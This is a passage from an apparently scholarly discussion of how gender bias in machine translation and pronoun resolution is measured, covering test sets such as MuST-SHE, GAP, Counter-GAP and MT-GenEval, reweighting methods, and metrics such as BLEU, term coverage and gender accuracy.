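Another objection is that a balanced set does not reflect real usage. If 70 per cent of the speakers in TED talks are men, a balanced test gives women more weight than they have in the talks.

Researchers measure a disparity by comparing accuracy for women with accuracy for men, and this comparison does not depend on how common each group is. They do need the real proportions to estimate how often viewers will encounter an error.

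On MuST-SHE's ambiguous Italian cases, the text model with no gender label chose the wrong gender for about 49 per cent of the scored words. In a collection where 70 per cent of such words were masculine, the error rate would be about 33 per cent, so the balanced set overstates how often viewers of that collection would meet an error. But the lower figure does not show that about three quarters of the errors would be on words referring to women, which would make up only 30 per cent of the scored words.

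A researcher can calculate the second figure from a balanced set by weighting the feminine and masculine accuracies. This works only if the feminine and masculine cases each resemble those in the real collection, and the cases in MuST-SHE's selected sentences don't resemble those in the whole talks.

It is also unclear which real usage a test set should reflect. For a woman translating her own biography, nearly all the important references are feminine, and the overall proportions of masculine and feminine references in TED talks are irrelevant.

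The proportions also vary between collections and languages. In *The Gender-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) counted a short list of nouns, such as "woman", "father" and "person", in two general translation test sets and a sample of web pages, with versions of the list in 55 languages. Averaged across languages, masculine nouns were more common in all three collections. But in the English side of the FLORES test set, feminine nouns made up 0.121 per cent of the words and masculine nouns 0.065 per cent. The counts are only a rough guide because they leave out pronouns. Grammar also affects them, since Spanish *abuelos* counts as masculine even when it means grandparents of both genders.

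Muller and colleagues recommend that developers report such counts for general data and, ideally, make the data more balanced. Reporting the counts seems useful, but changing a general test set is harder to justify if it is meant to represent ordinary text, because a separate balanced set can measure the disparity.

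## Equal numbers are not equal difficulty

A test set can have equal numbers of feminine and masculine cases and still have harder cases for one gender. If the feminine sentences are longer or more complicated, a system that ignores gender will make more mistakes on them, and the result will look like bias. The clearest example is pronoun resolution, where a system has to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

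### Extra names in GAP

In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) collected 8,908 examples from English Wikipedia, half with feminine pronouns and half with masculine ones. Each example pairs a pronoun with a name it may or may not refer to. Every passage provides two examples because it has two labelled names of the same gender. In "Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit her in a prison", the labelled names are Kathleen, whom "her" refers to, and Theresa.

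The search returned nine passages with a masculine pronoun for every one with a feminine pronoun, so Webster and colleagues kept a larger share of the feminine ones. Annotators then found many passages where both names, such as a stage name and a married name, belonged to the same woman. The researchers removed these and dropped some masculine passages to make the numbers equal again.

Webster and colleagues measured bias on GAP by dividing a system's F1 score on feminine examples by its F1 score on masculine ones. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the system does better on masculine examples. Four existing systems scored between 0.82 and 0.92. But a program that picked a name at random, without using the pronoun's gender, scored 0.90. Webster and colleagues suggested that this was because feminine pronouns had more other names near them. When the program could choose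 only between the two labelled names, its ratio rose to 1.06. They still kept the unadjusted ratio as GAP's measure of bias.

In *The Gap on GAP*, Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021) confirmed the suspicion by marking every personal name in the 2,000 test passages by hand.

| Average per passage | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Personal names | 6.30 | 5.55 |
| Position of the right name, counting outward from the pronoun | 2.32 | 1.86 |

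They also replaced F1 with accuracy. Under F1, a system that answers "Theresa" in the prison sentence scores lower than one that answers "Myra", even though both answers are equally wrong, because only Theresa is a labelled name. The random program's ratio was 0.849 when measured by accuracy, even further from 1.

The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) overlooks this problem, describing GAP as effectively containing "minimal pair scenarios across gender" and as comparably difficult for both genders. This description conflicts with the name counts and with the survey's own analysis of GAP's vocabulary, which found "librarian" and "caretaker" unusually often near feminine pronouns, and "driver" and "mechanic" near masculine ones. GAP is still used to test language models, for example in *DR.GAP* (2025), which tries to reduce their gender bias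 through prompting.

### Discarding or weighting examples

One remedy is to discard examples until the two halves match. If 60 feminine passages and 40 masculine ones each contain seven names, a researcher drops 20 of the feminine ones, then evens out the passages with every other number of names. Kocijan and colleagues calculated that matching either the number of names or the position of the correct name would leave 75 per cent of the test set. Matching both would leave less than 70 per cent, which would widen the margin of error by about 20 per cent. Matching further properties would remove more examples.

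Their alternative keeps the examples but lets some count more than others. Call the feminine examples *A*, the masculine examples *B* and the total number *n*. Each group *S*<sub>j</sub> contains the examples that share a property, such as having exactly six names. Every example *i* gets a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, and the weights must meet four conditions:

- No weight is negative, so a wrong answer can never raise the score: *w*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0.
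- The weights average 1: Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> = *n*.
- Both genders have the same total weight: Σ<sub>*A*</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>.
- Within each group that shares a property, both genders have the same total weight: Σ<sub>*A*∩*S*<sub>j</sub></sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>*B*∩*S*<sub>j</sub></sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>.

Many sets of weights can satisfy these conditions. The method chooses one that minimises

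Σ<sub>pairs in *A*</sub> max(*w*<sub>i</sub>, *w*<sub>j</sub>) + Σ<sub>pairs in *B*</sub> max(*w*<sub>i</sub>, *w*<sub>j</sub>)

where each sum runs over all pairs of examples of one gender. Because the total weight is fixed, this amounts to keeping the weights within each gender as close together as the conditions allow. Kocijan and colleagues prove that it also minimises the most that weighting could change a system's accuracy for either gender, whichever examples the system gets right. The conditions and the aim can all be written as linear expressions, so standard software for linear programming can find the weights.

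In a small invented example with four passages for each gender, a random guess is right half the time when a passage has two names and a quarter of the time when it has four names.

| | Passages with two names | Passages with four names | Random guess, unweighted (%) | Random guess, weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 1, with weight 2 | 3, with weight ⅔ each | 31.25 | 37.5 |
| Masculine | 3, with weight ⅔ each | 1, with weight 2 | 43.75 | 37.5 |

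Without weights, the guesser's ratio is 0.71. With them, it is 1.

Kocijan and colleagues checked their weights for GAP with the random program and with simple rules that choose a name by its distance from the pronoun.

| Rule | Ratio without weights | Ratio with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a name at random | 0.849 | 1.000 |
| Pick the closest name | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| Pick the second closest name | 0.882 | 1.000 |
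| Pick the third closest name | 1.347 | 1.006 |

None of these rules uses gender, yet without weights most seem biased against women and the last seems biased against men. The weights equalise exactly the properties the rules depend on, so the return to 1 confirms only that the calculation works. The two halves of GAP may still differ in difficulty in other ways.

The weights made little difference to real models. They changed the ratio by 0.01 or less for 12 of the 16 models that Kocijan and colleagues tested, and the largest change was from 0.93 to 0.90. The ratio for the large version of SpanBERT went from 0.94 to 0.93, so the extra names do not explain why it did worse on women. The researchers suggest that better models are less affected by the number and distance of names.

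Weighting can make a few unusual examples count for a great deal. Nine passages had weights between 4.8 and 9.7, all of them masculine and from groups with very few masculine examples. Kocijan and colleagues therefore recommend a trimmed version that leaves out passages with more than 15 names and those where the right name is the fifth closest or further away. It keeps 1,670 passages, and the ten largest weights average 3.3 instead of 6.3.

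Weighting also corrects only for the properties that a researcher has measured, and GAP's feminine and masculine passages may differ in many others.

### Four versions of the same passage

Another remedy is to test the same content with each gender, using counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the gender of the people in them. Kocijan and colleagues were wary of making such pairs from GAP, because swapping genders in Wikipedia text can produce false statements about historical figures or about men giving birth. *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) draws on fiction instead, where this happens less often.

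The passages come from a search of 1,575 books. Each is up to five sentences long and contains an ambiguous pronoun, exactly two men's names and exactly two women's names. Software then made three more versions of each passage by swapping names and, where the gender changed, words such as "lady" and "gentleman".

| Version | The remark | Pronoun | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Maria suggests that Julia likes Herbert | he | Tom |
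| Same gender, names exchanged | Julia suggests that Maria likes Tom | he | Herbert |
| Opposite gender, first version | Tom suggests that Herbert likes Julia | she | Maria |
| Opposite gender, second version | Herbert suggests that Tom likes Maria | she | Julia |

Three people marked the answer in every version. Xie and colleagues dropped a whole group if the answer was not in the same place in every version, if any version contradicted common sense, or if the passage mentioned real people. They then dropped more groups at random so that half the original passages had a feminine pronoun. This left 1,002 of the 2,585 groups, with 4,008 passages.

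Researchers can use pairs to look beyond average accuracy, which can hide bias. Suppose a system is right about the men and wrong about the women in one group, and the reverse in another group of the same size. Its accuracy is 50 per cent for both genders, although gender determined every answer. Xie and colleagues call this bias cancellation.

Their own measure counts how often a change of version turns a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. Each group has four ways to compare a masculine version with a feminine one, and two ways to compare versions of the same gender. The measure is

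Δ*I* = *I*<sub>across</sub> − *I*<sub>within</sub>

where *I*<sub>across</sub> is the share of comparisons across genders in which one answer is right and the other wrong, and *I*<sub>within</sub> is the same share for comparisons within a gender. Subtracting the second share matters because a model may get confused when the names move, even if the gender stays the same. Here is an example with three groups:

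| Group | Masculine versions | Feminine versions | Changes across genders | Changes within genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, right | Wrong, wrong | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 2 | Wrong, wrong | Right, right | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 3 | Right, wrong | Right, wrong | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 3 of 6 right | 3 of 6 right | 10 of 12 (83%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

The accuracies are equal, but Δ*I* is 50 percentage points. The first two groups raise it because their answers differ by gender. The third lowers it because its answers differ by name rather than by gender. A group with a single wrong answer adds nothing, since the answer changes in half of the comparisons between genders and half of those within a gender. If a system's errors are random and equally common for both genders, Δ*I* is zero on average.

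Xie and colleagues tested four models. The table gives the accuracy gap (masculine minus feminine) and the inconsistency measures, all in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy gap | Across genders | Within genders | Δ*I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 3.59 | 20.76 | 15.97 | 4.79 |
| BERT, large | 0.50 | 12.57 | 10.28 | 2.30 |
| SpanBERT, base | 2.30 | 13.62 | 11.08 | 2.54 |
| SpanBERT, large | 1.85 | 7.53 | 6.04 | 1.50 |

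Every figure for Δ*I* is statistically significant, but the accuracy gap for the large BERT model is not. That model probably had biases in both directions that largely cancelled out. Without the version that exchanges only the names, a researcher might have attributed all 20.76 points of the base BERT model's inconsistency to gender, although most of it also occurred when the gender stayed the same.

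Δ*I* does not show which gender a model favours, so it cannot replace separate accuracies for each gender. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues trained the base version of SpanBERT on extra copies of its training data, with gendered words swapped and names replaced by placeholders. Its Δ*I* stayed at 2.54, but its accuracy gap in favour of men rose from 2.30 to 5.14 points.

Counter-GAP also provides evidence that content affects the apparent direction of bias. These are the results for the large version of SpanBERT:

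| Test set | Masculine accuracy (%) | Feminine accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP, from Wikipedia | 85.10 | 79.80 | +5.30 |
| Original passages only, from fiction | 75.25 | 78.44 | −3.19 |
| All four versions, from fiction | 77.25 | 75.40 | +1.85 |

The model did better on men in Wikipedia and on women in the original fiction passages. When the same stories were told about both genders, it did slightly better on men, probably because the original feminine passages happened to be easier. With only 501 original passages for each gender, the gap of 3.19 points is within the margin of error of about 5. The 8.5-point contrast between Wikipedia and fiction is too large to attribute to chance.

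### Pairs for translation

The counterfactual subset of MT-GenEval uses the same idea for translation from English into eight languages. Currey and colleagues built it in three stages:

1. Software searched Wikipedia for sentences with gendered words. Annotators kept those that showed the gender of at least one person, mentioned nobody of another gender and contained no first names.
2. Annotators rewrote each sentence for the opposite gender by changing every word that showed it.
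3. Professional translators translated the original from scratch, then edited that translation to fit the rewritten sentence. This prevented differences in wording that had nothing to do with gender.

One of the sentences is "Having served his apprenticeship Crookall became a master painter". The Spanish translation has *maestro pintor*, and changing "his" to "her" would require *maestra pintora*. The test portion has 600 sentences in 300 pairs, and the two translations in each pair differ in gender.

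A pair counts as correct only if the system gets both sentences right. This stops a system from earning credit for a form it would have used anyway.

| System | Sentences right (%) | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the masculine | 50 | 0 |
| Chooses a gender at random for each sentence | 50 | 25 |
| Right about every man and half the women | 75 | 50 |

The share of correct pairs cannot exceed the lower of the two accuracies, so a system cannot make up for errors on women by doing well on men. But a system that always used the feminine would also score zero, so the score does not show which gender a system favours.

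Currey and colleagues used the subset to compare translation models trained with and without extra data chosen to balance the genders. The extra data raised the share of correct pairs from 63.0 to 72.0 per cent in French and from 79.7 to 87.0 per cent in Russian. In German the share barely changed, from 71.0 to 70.3 per cent.

The automatic scoring is less strict than the pair rule suggests. A translation fails only if it contains a word that appears in the wrong-gender reference but not in the correct one. Merx and colleagues point out that an empty output would therefore get full marks, and the untranslated English would score at least 90.7 per cent. Under their stricter rule, which also requires a word in the correct gender, Gemma-3-27B averaged 59.2 per cent over the eight languages, against 72.8 under the official one. Some of the difference may come from correct synonyms that do not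 appear in the reference. Telling the model the person's gender raised the strict score to 65.2 per cent, even though every sentence already indicated that gender.

Nobody has established how well the automatic score matches human judgment on these pairs. Currey and colleagues tried, but the people judging the translations disagreed too often for the results to be useful.

### What pairing costs

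The rules that make sentences easy to swap also narrow what the test covers. MT-GenEval's pairs contain no first names, so they cannot test whether a system treats "Mary" as a gender cue. Currey and colleagues left names out because a model may associate a name with one gender, and that association would conflict with the other cues after a swap. Counter-GAP keeps names but needs an extra version of each passage to separate the effect of names from the effect of gender.

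The pairs also leave out sentences that mention both women and men. A system can give one person the gender of another in such sentences, so leaving them out may make it look more reliable than it is. Pairs can include both genders, as in Counter-GAP, where every passage has two men and two women who exchange roles. For translation, though, the annotators would have to change the forms for several people at once in each of the eight languages.

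Other sentences drop out because swapping the gender would make them absurd or false. Sentences about a pregnancy or the first woman to hold an office, for example, have no plausible masculine counterpart. Such sentences are common in writing about women, and a system should translate them correctly too. They often contain several gender cues, so leaving them out could make the feminine half of a test harder than ordinary text about women.

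Annotators can also undo the equality that pairing is meant to create. The annotator who changed "nurse" to "male nurse" gave the masculine version an extra cue that the feminine version lacked, so a system could do better on the masculine sentence simply because it was clearer. Currey and colleagues had people review the annotations, but warn that other errors may remain.

Edited sentences are not naturally occurring, but in Counter-GAP the editing did not make passages noticeably harder. For each of the four models, accuracy on passages with the original gender was within 0.6 points of accuracy on passages with the opposite gender. This check covers only English fiction and pronoun resolution. It also provides little evidence about whether anyone would write the edited sentences, a concern because about half of the passages come from historical novels, in which women and men often behave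 according to the conventions of their time.

### When the content is part of the bias

Removing differences in content is right when testing whether a system reacts to gender itself. Xie and colleagues define bias this way, as a model's reliance on gender where it should rely on meaning. But someone who uses a system on Wikipedia will encounter the extra names. If those names cause more mistakes about women, the system serves women worse even when it treats "he" and "she" identically. A pair would not reveal this, because both versions contain the same number of names.

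Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, will usually perform differently for two groups whose data differ. Unequal accuracy therefore does not prove that the model is at fault, and a model could still be unfair even if its accuracy were equal for both groups.

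They recommend adding a weighted comparison to the ordinary comparison between groups, and stating the assumed reason the groups differ. In the simplest case, the groups have different mixes of inputs, but the same input leads to the same outcome in both. Weighting the data so that the mixes match then removes the difference in performance that the inputs explain. In other cases, a difference can remain even for the best possible model. If the test data are also a biased sample of the population, both the ordinary and weighted comparisons may be invalid unless we know how the data were selected.

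Treating the number of names in GAP as a nuisance assumes that it is unrelated to the bias a researcher wants to measure. That assumption is reasonable in a test of how a model handles pronouns, but less so for unfamiliar words, which Kocijan and colleagues give as an example of a difference that should stay in the data. If developers build a system's vocabulary from text that is mostly about men, text about women will contain more words missing from that vocabulary. The resulting errors come from biased training data, and using weights to cancel them out would hide that bias. Kocijan and colleagues therefore try to minimize changes to properties they have not identified. Researchers who use counterfactual pairs cannot choose which differences in content to keep, because the pairs remove all of them.

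MuST-SHE's feminine and masculine cases come from different sentences, so they could differ in difficulty. The number of people mentioned matters less than in GAP, because the choice is still between a feminine and a masculine form. But one half might have more nouns, longer sentences or cues that are further from the words they affect. Using the part-of-speech labels that Savoldi and colleagues added in 2022, a researcher could check whether one half has more nouns and, if necessary, weight the cases so that both genders have the same mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Reporting the accuracy gap with and without weighting would show how much of it comes from differences in that mix.

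## Separating gender accuracy from overall translation quality

Bentivogli and colleagues wanted equal numbers of feminine and masculine cases so that researchers could measure gender accuracy separately from a system's overall performance. Equal numbers stop a system from gaining points by using the masculine everywhere, but they don't change how a score treats all the other words in a translation. For example, their cascade system, which transcribes speech and then translates the transcript, produced much better French feminine forms when given a label for the speaker's gender, but its BLEU score stayed the same.

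BLEU can also rise when gender accuracy does not. In an example from Savoldi, a woman says "But I was glad it was all over", and the reference translation is *Ma ero contenta fosse tutto finito*. One system writes *Ma ero contento d'averlo finito*. Another, which received a gender label, writes *Ma ero contento fosse tutto finito*. The second output matches more of the reference, so it scores higher, but both use the masculine *contento* instead of *contenta*. A researcher who looked only at BLEU might conclude that the label improved gender translation, when the gain came from the end of the sentence.

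Separating gender accuracy from overall translation quality takes more than balancing masculine and feminine cases. Someone also has to label the gender-marked words in each reference translation, and the metric has to score those words separately from the rest.

### BLEU with a swapped reference

MuST-SHE's swapped references let researchers separate gender accuracy from overall translation quality while still using BLEU. A researcher scores the same output against the correct reference and against a copy whose gender-marked words have the opposite gender, then subtracts the second score from the first. The references are otherwise identical, so only those words can produce a difference.

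Suppose a system translates "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" perfectly, as *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai*. BLEU counts matching sequences of one to four words:

| Length of sequence | Matches with correct reference | Matches with swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Two words | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Three words | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Four words | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

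Over a whole test set, a positive difference means the system tends to produce the correct gender. A negative difference on feminine cases would indicate a strong masculine bias.

Bentivogli and colleagues used this method to compare the cascade with an end-to-end system, which translates directly from the recording. These are the French results:

| System | BLEU, correct | BLEU, swapped | Difference | Difference, feminine cases | Difference, masculine cases |
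|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 27.9 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Cascade | 32.2 | 30.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Cascade with label | 32.2 | 28.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

In French, the cascade beat the end-to-end system by 4.3 points on the correct references, but both systems scored 2.1 points higher on the correct references than on the wrong-gender ones. The cascade's lead therefore came from aspects of translation other than gender. In Italian, the cascade led by 2.6 points, and the difference between correct and wrong-gender references was 1.8 for both systems. The French results also show the effect of the label, which did not show up in ordinary BLEU scores, and the masculine bias of the two systems without the label.

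This difference still depends partly on general quality, because a correct word raises BLEU more when its neighbours also match. A clumsy translation such as *Io ero nata, poi cresciuta in India* has both feminine forms right, but it shares only those two words with the correct reference and no sequences of two or more words. Swapping the genders therefore lowers its score much less than the perfect translation's, so two systems with the same gender accuracy could have different results. The differences are also small, since MuST-SHE has fewer than two gender-marked words per sentence on average.

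### Matching individual words

Bentivogli and colleagues also counted the gender-marked words directly, calculating the percentage of annotated words that appeared in the output in the correct gender and the percentage that appeared in the wrong one. Each annotated word could match only once, so a system could not gain by repeating it.

For French feminine words, the cascade produced the correct form in 39.6 per cent of cases and the wrong gender in 26.2 per cent. The remaining 34.2 per cent did not appear in either gender, so more than half of the words without a correct match were missing rather than given the wrong gender.

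Subtracting the wrong matches from the correct ones does not solve this problem. A system that reproduces more of the annotated words can get a larger difference even if it chooses the right gender no more often. Over all French words, the difference was 29.1 points for the cascade and 27.0 for the end-to-end system. Bentivogli and colleagues concluded that the end-to-end system was worse at gender in French, although the two systems were level on the BLEU difference.

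### Term coverage and gender accuracy

Gaido and colleagues replaced these figures with two measures that keep missing words and wrong genders apart. Let *N* be the number of annotated words, *C* the number that a system produces in the correct gender, and *W* the number that it produces in the wrong gender. Then

term coverage = (*C* + *W*) / *N*

gender accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *W*)

If the system writes *Sono nata e cresciuto in India*, it produces both annotated words, one in each gender, so its coverage is 100 per cent and its gender accuracy is 50 per cent. If it writes *Sono nata e ho vissuto a Mumbai* (I was born and lived in Mumbai), coverage is 50 per cent and accuracy is 100 per cent. The first translation omits the city, but this affects neither measure.

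The earlier results can be converted into coverage and gender accuracy. For the cascade's feminine words in French, coverage is 39.6 + 26.2 = 65.8 per cent, and gender accuracy is 39.6 / 65.8, or about 60 per cent. The other figures below come from the same calculation, which assumes that systems seldom produce both forms of the same word, since such a word would be counted twice.

| System and gender of French words | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Coverage (%) | Gender accuracy (%) |
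|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, feminine | 35.8 | 25.0 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| End-to-end, masculine | 55.3 | 13.8 | 69.1 | 80.0 |
| Cascade, feminine | 39.6 | 26.2 | 65.8 | 60.2 |
| Cascade, masculine | 58.7 | 15.2 | 73.9 | 79.4 |
| Cascade with label, feminine | 53.8 | 11.8 | 65.6 | 82.0 |
| Cascade with label, masculine | 60.3 | 10.7 | 71.0 | 84.9 |

Bentivogli and colleagues report a difference of 13.8 points between correct and wrong matches for the end-to-end system's feminine words. Their percentages give a difference of 10.8, so the reported figure is probably a mistake.

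The conversion also changes the French comparison. Over all words, the end-to-end system had 46.0 per cent correct and 19.0 per cent wrong matches, and the cascade had 49.6 and 20.5 per cent. Gender accuracy is 70.8 per cent for both. The formulas explain why the subtraction suggested otherwise:

(*C* − *W*) / *N* = term coverage × (2 × gender accuracy − 1)

The cascade's coverage was 70.1 per cent and the end-to-end system's was 65.0. This difference accounts for the whole gap between their scores of 29.1 and 27.0. Savoldi checked the 2020 findings with the newer measures and found them consistent. The newer measures do confirm the masculine bias, but they don't support the claim that the end-to-end system was worse at gender in French.

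### What an equal score can hide

The two systems had equal gender accuracy, but their strengths may have differed. The next table shows their gender accuracy on feminine words, converted in the same way, for ambiguous cases such as "I was born" and for unambiguous ones.

| System | Italian, ambiguous (%) | Italian, unambiguous (%) | French, ambiguous (%) | French, unambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
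| End-to-end | 49.5 | 66.4 | 46.3 | 68.9 |
| Cascade | 31.5 | 75.7 | 35.2 | 78.3 |
| Cascade with label | 80.5 | 75.2 | 88.5 | 78.6 |

The end-to-end system did better on ambiguous cases, where it could use the speaker's voice. The cascade loses the voice when it transcribes the recording, but it was better at using cues in the text. Bentivogli and colleagues attribute the cascade's advantage to its training data, which included 120 million sentence pairs for French and 70 million for Italian, while the end-to-end system had only a small fraction of that.

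These figures also make it less likely that the label interfered with the Italian cascade's unambiguous cases. The system's correct matches on feminine words fell by two points, mostly because it reproduced fewer of the words. Coverage fell from 64.6 to 62.4 per cent, while gender accuracy barely changed, from 75.7 to 75.2 per cent.

### Good translations with the wrong gender

Gaido and colleagues' experiments separate gender accuracy from translation quality most clearly. They compared a system that translated written transcripts with several speech translation systems. The table gives BLEU scores on MuST-SHE for Italian, with coverage and gender accuracy on the ambiguous cases.

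| System | BLEU | Coverage (%) | Gender accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 33.59 | 63.83 | 51.45 |
| Speech, trained to imitate the text system | 23.58 | 56.05 | 51.76 |
| Speech, after further training | 27.51 | 56.17 | 56.26 |
| Speech, one model with a gender label | 26.36 | 56.91 | 64.86 |
| Speech, separate models for women and men | 27.79 | 58.02 | 87.02 |

The text system had the best BLEU score by nearly six points and the best coverage, but chose the right gender only about half the time. The last system had much better gender accuracy. It consists of two models, one with extra training on talks by women and the other on talks by men, and someone who knows the speaker's gender chooses between them. The results in French were similar. The text system scored 39.61 BLEU and 52.08 per cent gender accuracy, while the separate models scored 34.61 BLEU and 86.45 per cent.

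This comparison was unfair because the text system had no information about the speaker. Comparing the separate models with the speech system they were built from is a better way to judge the measures. Their gender accuracy differs by 31 points but their BLEU by only 0.28, because the gender-marked words in the ambiguous cases make up less than 3 per cent of all the words in MuST-SHE.

Better translation can accompany worse treatment of gender. In Italian, the speech system without a label scored 27.51 BLEU, six points more than the earlier end-to-end system, but its gender accuracy on ambiguous feminine words was 33.6 per cent, compared with about 49.5 for the earlier system. Gaido and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the training step in which the speech system learned to imitate the text system. The speech system benefited from what the text system had learned from a large amount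 of written data, but it also learned to use the masculine for speakers whose gender the text did not reveal.

Gaido and colleagues also used the annotated words to test systems on recordings paired with the opposite gender label, taking the swapped references as the correct answers. In Italian, the separate models followed a masculine label on women's voices for 94.2 per cent of covered words, and a feminine label on men's voices for 64.6 per cent. The single labelled model followed the label less than half the time in either case, so it was still relying on the voice. This matters for transgender speakers and others whose voices may not match the forms they want in a translation. BLEU against the original references would not have shown which information each system used.

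### Words that do not match

Coverage in these experiments was about 50 to 64 per cent, so gender accuracy leaves out a large share of the annotated words. Gaido and colleagues examined the missing words in 100 sentences translated by each of three speech systems. About a third had been mistranslated. One system translated "When I was a kid" into French as *Quand j'ai été tuée* (When I was killed).

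The other two thirds were in fluent translations that used different words. For a speaker who "was elected", two systems wrote *Fui selezionata* (I was selected), which has the right gender but not the annotated word. All three systems translated "paralyzed me", said of an accident, as *mi paralizzò*, a verb form that does not mark gender.

The missing words could in principle change which system scores higher. Gaido and colleagues' separate models produced about 50 per cent of all the annotated Italian words in the correct gender, and would have reached 92 per cent if every missing word had also been correct. The corresponding range for the text system is 33 to 69 per cent. These ranges overlap, but the text system would score higher only if the share of missing words with the right gender were at least 49 percentage points higher than for the separate models. Such a large difference is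 hard to believe, but missing words could much more easily reverse a gap of a few points between systems.

Another problem is that each system is scored on a different set of words. Suppose a system produces 60 feminine words correctly and 40 wrongly. A new version rephrases 30 of the correct ones so that they no longer mark gender. Its gender accuracy falls from 60 to 43 per cent, although it makes no new errors. This could happen because verbs are easier to rephrase than nouns, and systems make fewer gender errors on verbs. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing coverage for each gender and comparing systems on the words that both produced.

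Currey and colleagues handle missing words differently. In MT-GenEval, a translation fails only if it contains a word that appears in the wrong-gender reference but not in the correct one. For the male librarian who is run over by a car, those words are *bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*. If capitalization is ignored, the article *la* does not count because it also occurs in the correct reference, in *la biblioteca* (the library).

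Here is how the different methods would treat five translations of "I was elected", said by a woman, when the reference is *Sono stata eletta*:

| Translation | Correct word matches | Gender accuracy | MT-GenEval's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sono stata eletta* | 2 of 2 | 100% | Pass |
| *Sono stato eletto* | 0 of 2 | 0% | Fail |
| *Fui selezionata* (feminine) | 0 of 2 | Not scored | Pass |
| *Fui selezionato* (masculine) | 0 of 2 | Not scored | Pass |
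| *Ho vinto le elezioni* (I won the election) | 0 of 2 | Not scored | Pass |

MT-GenEval's rule credits good synonyms and wording that avoids gender, but it also accepts the fourth translation, which wrongly makes the speaker a man. Gender accuracy avoids that mistake by leaving the sentence out of the score. To score it correctly, either method would need a longer list of acceptable words or software that identifies the gender of any word in the output.

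The automatic rule agreed reasonably well with professional translators on the 600 contextual sentences they judged. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.80 in Hindi to 0.89 in Spanish. The rule is accurate enough to detect large differences between systems, but not small ones.

### When quality itself depends on gender

A more fundamental objection is that gender and general quality may not be separate in the first place. A system could choose every feminine form correctly and still translate the rest of a sentence worse when it is about a woman. Currey and colleagues give an example from one of their own German models. The English sentences differ only in one word:

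- "We had to repair our relationship because I wanted my father back" became *weil ich meinen Vater wollte* (because I wanted my father).
- The version with "mother" became *weil ich meine Mutter pflegte* (because I took care of my mother).

Both translations have the right gender, so both would get full marks for gender accuracy. But changing "father" to "mother" also changed the verb, and the second translation means something quite different from the English.

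To look for such effects, Currey and colleagues subtracted the BLEU score for the feminine sentences in their counterfactual pairs from the score for the masculine ones. The table gives the range of these differences across three commercial systems in 2022.

| Target language | Masculine minus feminine (BLEU points) |
|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Hindi | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Italian | 9.0 to 9.2 |
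| French | 9.2 to 11.0 |
| Spanish | 11.0 to 11.3 |
| German | 12.3 to 13.0 |
| Portuguese | 12.3 to 13.2 |
| Russian | 12.9 to 15.3 |

The average gap is 9.6 points, or about 11.0 without Arabic, which would normally indicate a clear difference in quality. Some of it must come from gender errors, though, because when a system uses masculine forms for a woman, neither those words nor the longer sequences containing them match the feminine reference.

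Gendered words alone can change a BLEU score by a very large amount. *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) scored the same output from Meta's translation model NLLB against masculine and feminine references, so only the gendered words in the references could account for any gap. In Catalan, the output scored 49.13 BLEU against the masculine references and 28.14 against the feminine ones. The gap was 4.7 points in Russian, 4.4 in Romanian and 1.1 in Czech.

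The sentences in that experiment came from templates, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary text. In MuST-SHE, swapping the genders in the reference never changed a system's overall BLEU score by more than 3.6 points. But those systems were probably less accurate than commercial ones, and a wrong gender form lowers BLEU more when the surrounding words match the reference. BLEU therefore can't show how much of MT-GenEval's gap comes from gendered words. Recalculating the gap on only the pairs where the system got both genders right would give a better estimate.

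Currey and colleagues asked a native German speaker to check the sentences with the largest gaps between the masculine and feminine versions, in either direction. Most showed real differences in quality in parts unrelated to gender, even though those parts were identical in English. The differences were larger when the masculine version was better. This is good evidence that the effect exists, but one person checked a small sample of extreme cases, so it does not show how common the effect is or how much of the average gap it explains.

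The models that Currey and colleagues trained on public data showed almost no gap, with masculine scores between 0.2 points lower and 1.0 higher than feminine ones. Those models still made many gender errors. The basic French model, for instance, had a gap of 0.5 but got both sentences right in only 63.0 per cent of pairs. All the scores were below 16 BLEU, so the translations had few word sequences matching the reference that a wrong gender form could disrupt. Neither a small quality gap nor a high BLEU score therefore proves that a model translates gender well.

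More recently, *FairTranslate* (2025) tested four large language models translating from English into French and found a pattern similar to the commercial results. The models scored highest on masculine sentences and lowest on gender-inclusive ones, both in BLEU and in COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings.

### Gender bias in automatic quality estimators

Replacing BLEU with a newer measure may not solve the problem, because the new measure may also be gender-biased. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 quality estimators, which are models that score a translation without a reference translation. Seven were neural models built for the purpose, and four were general language models prompted for a score.

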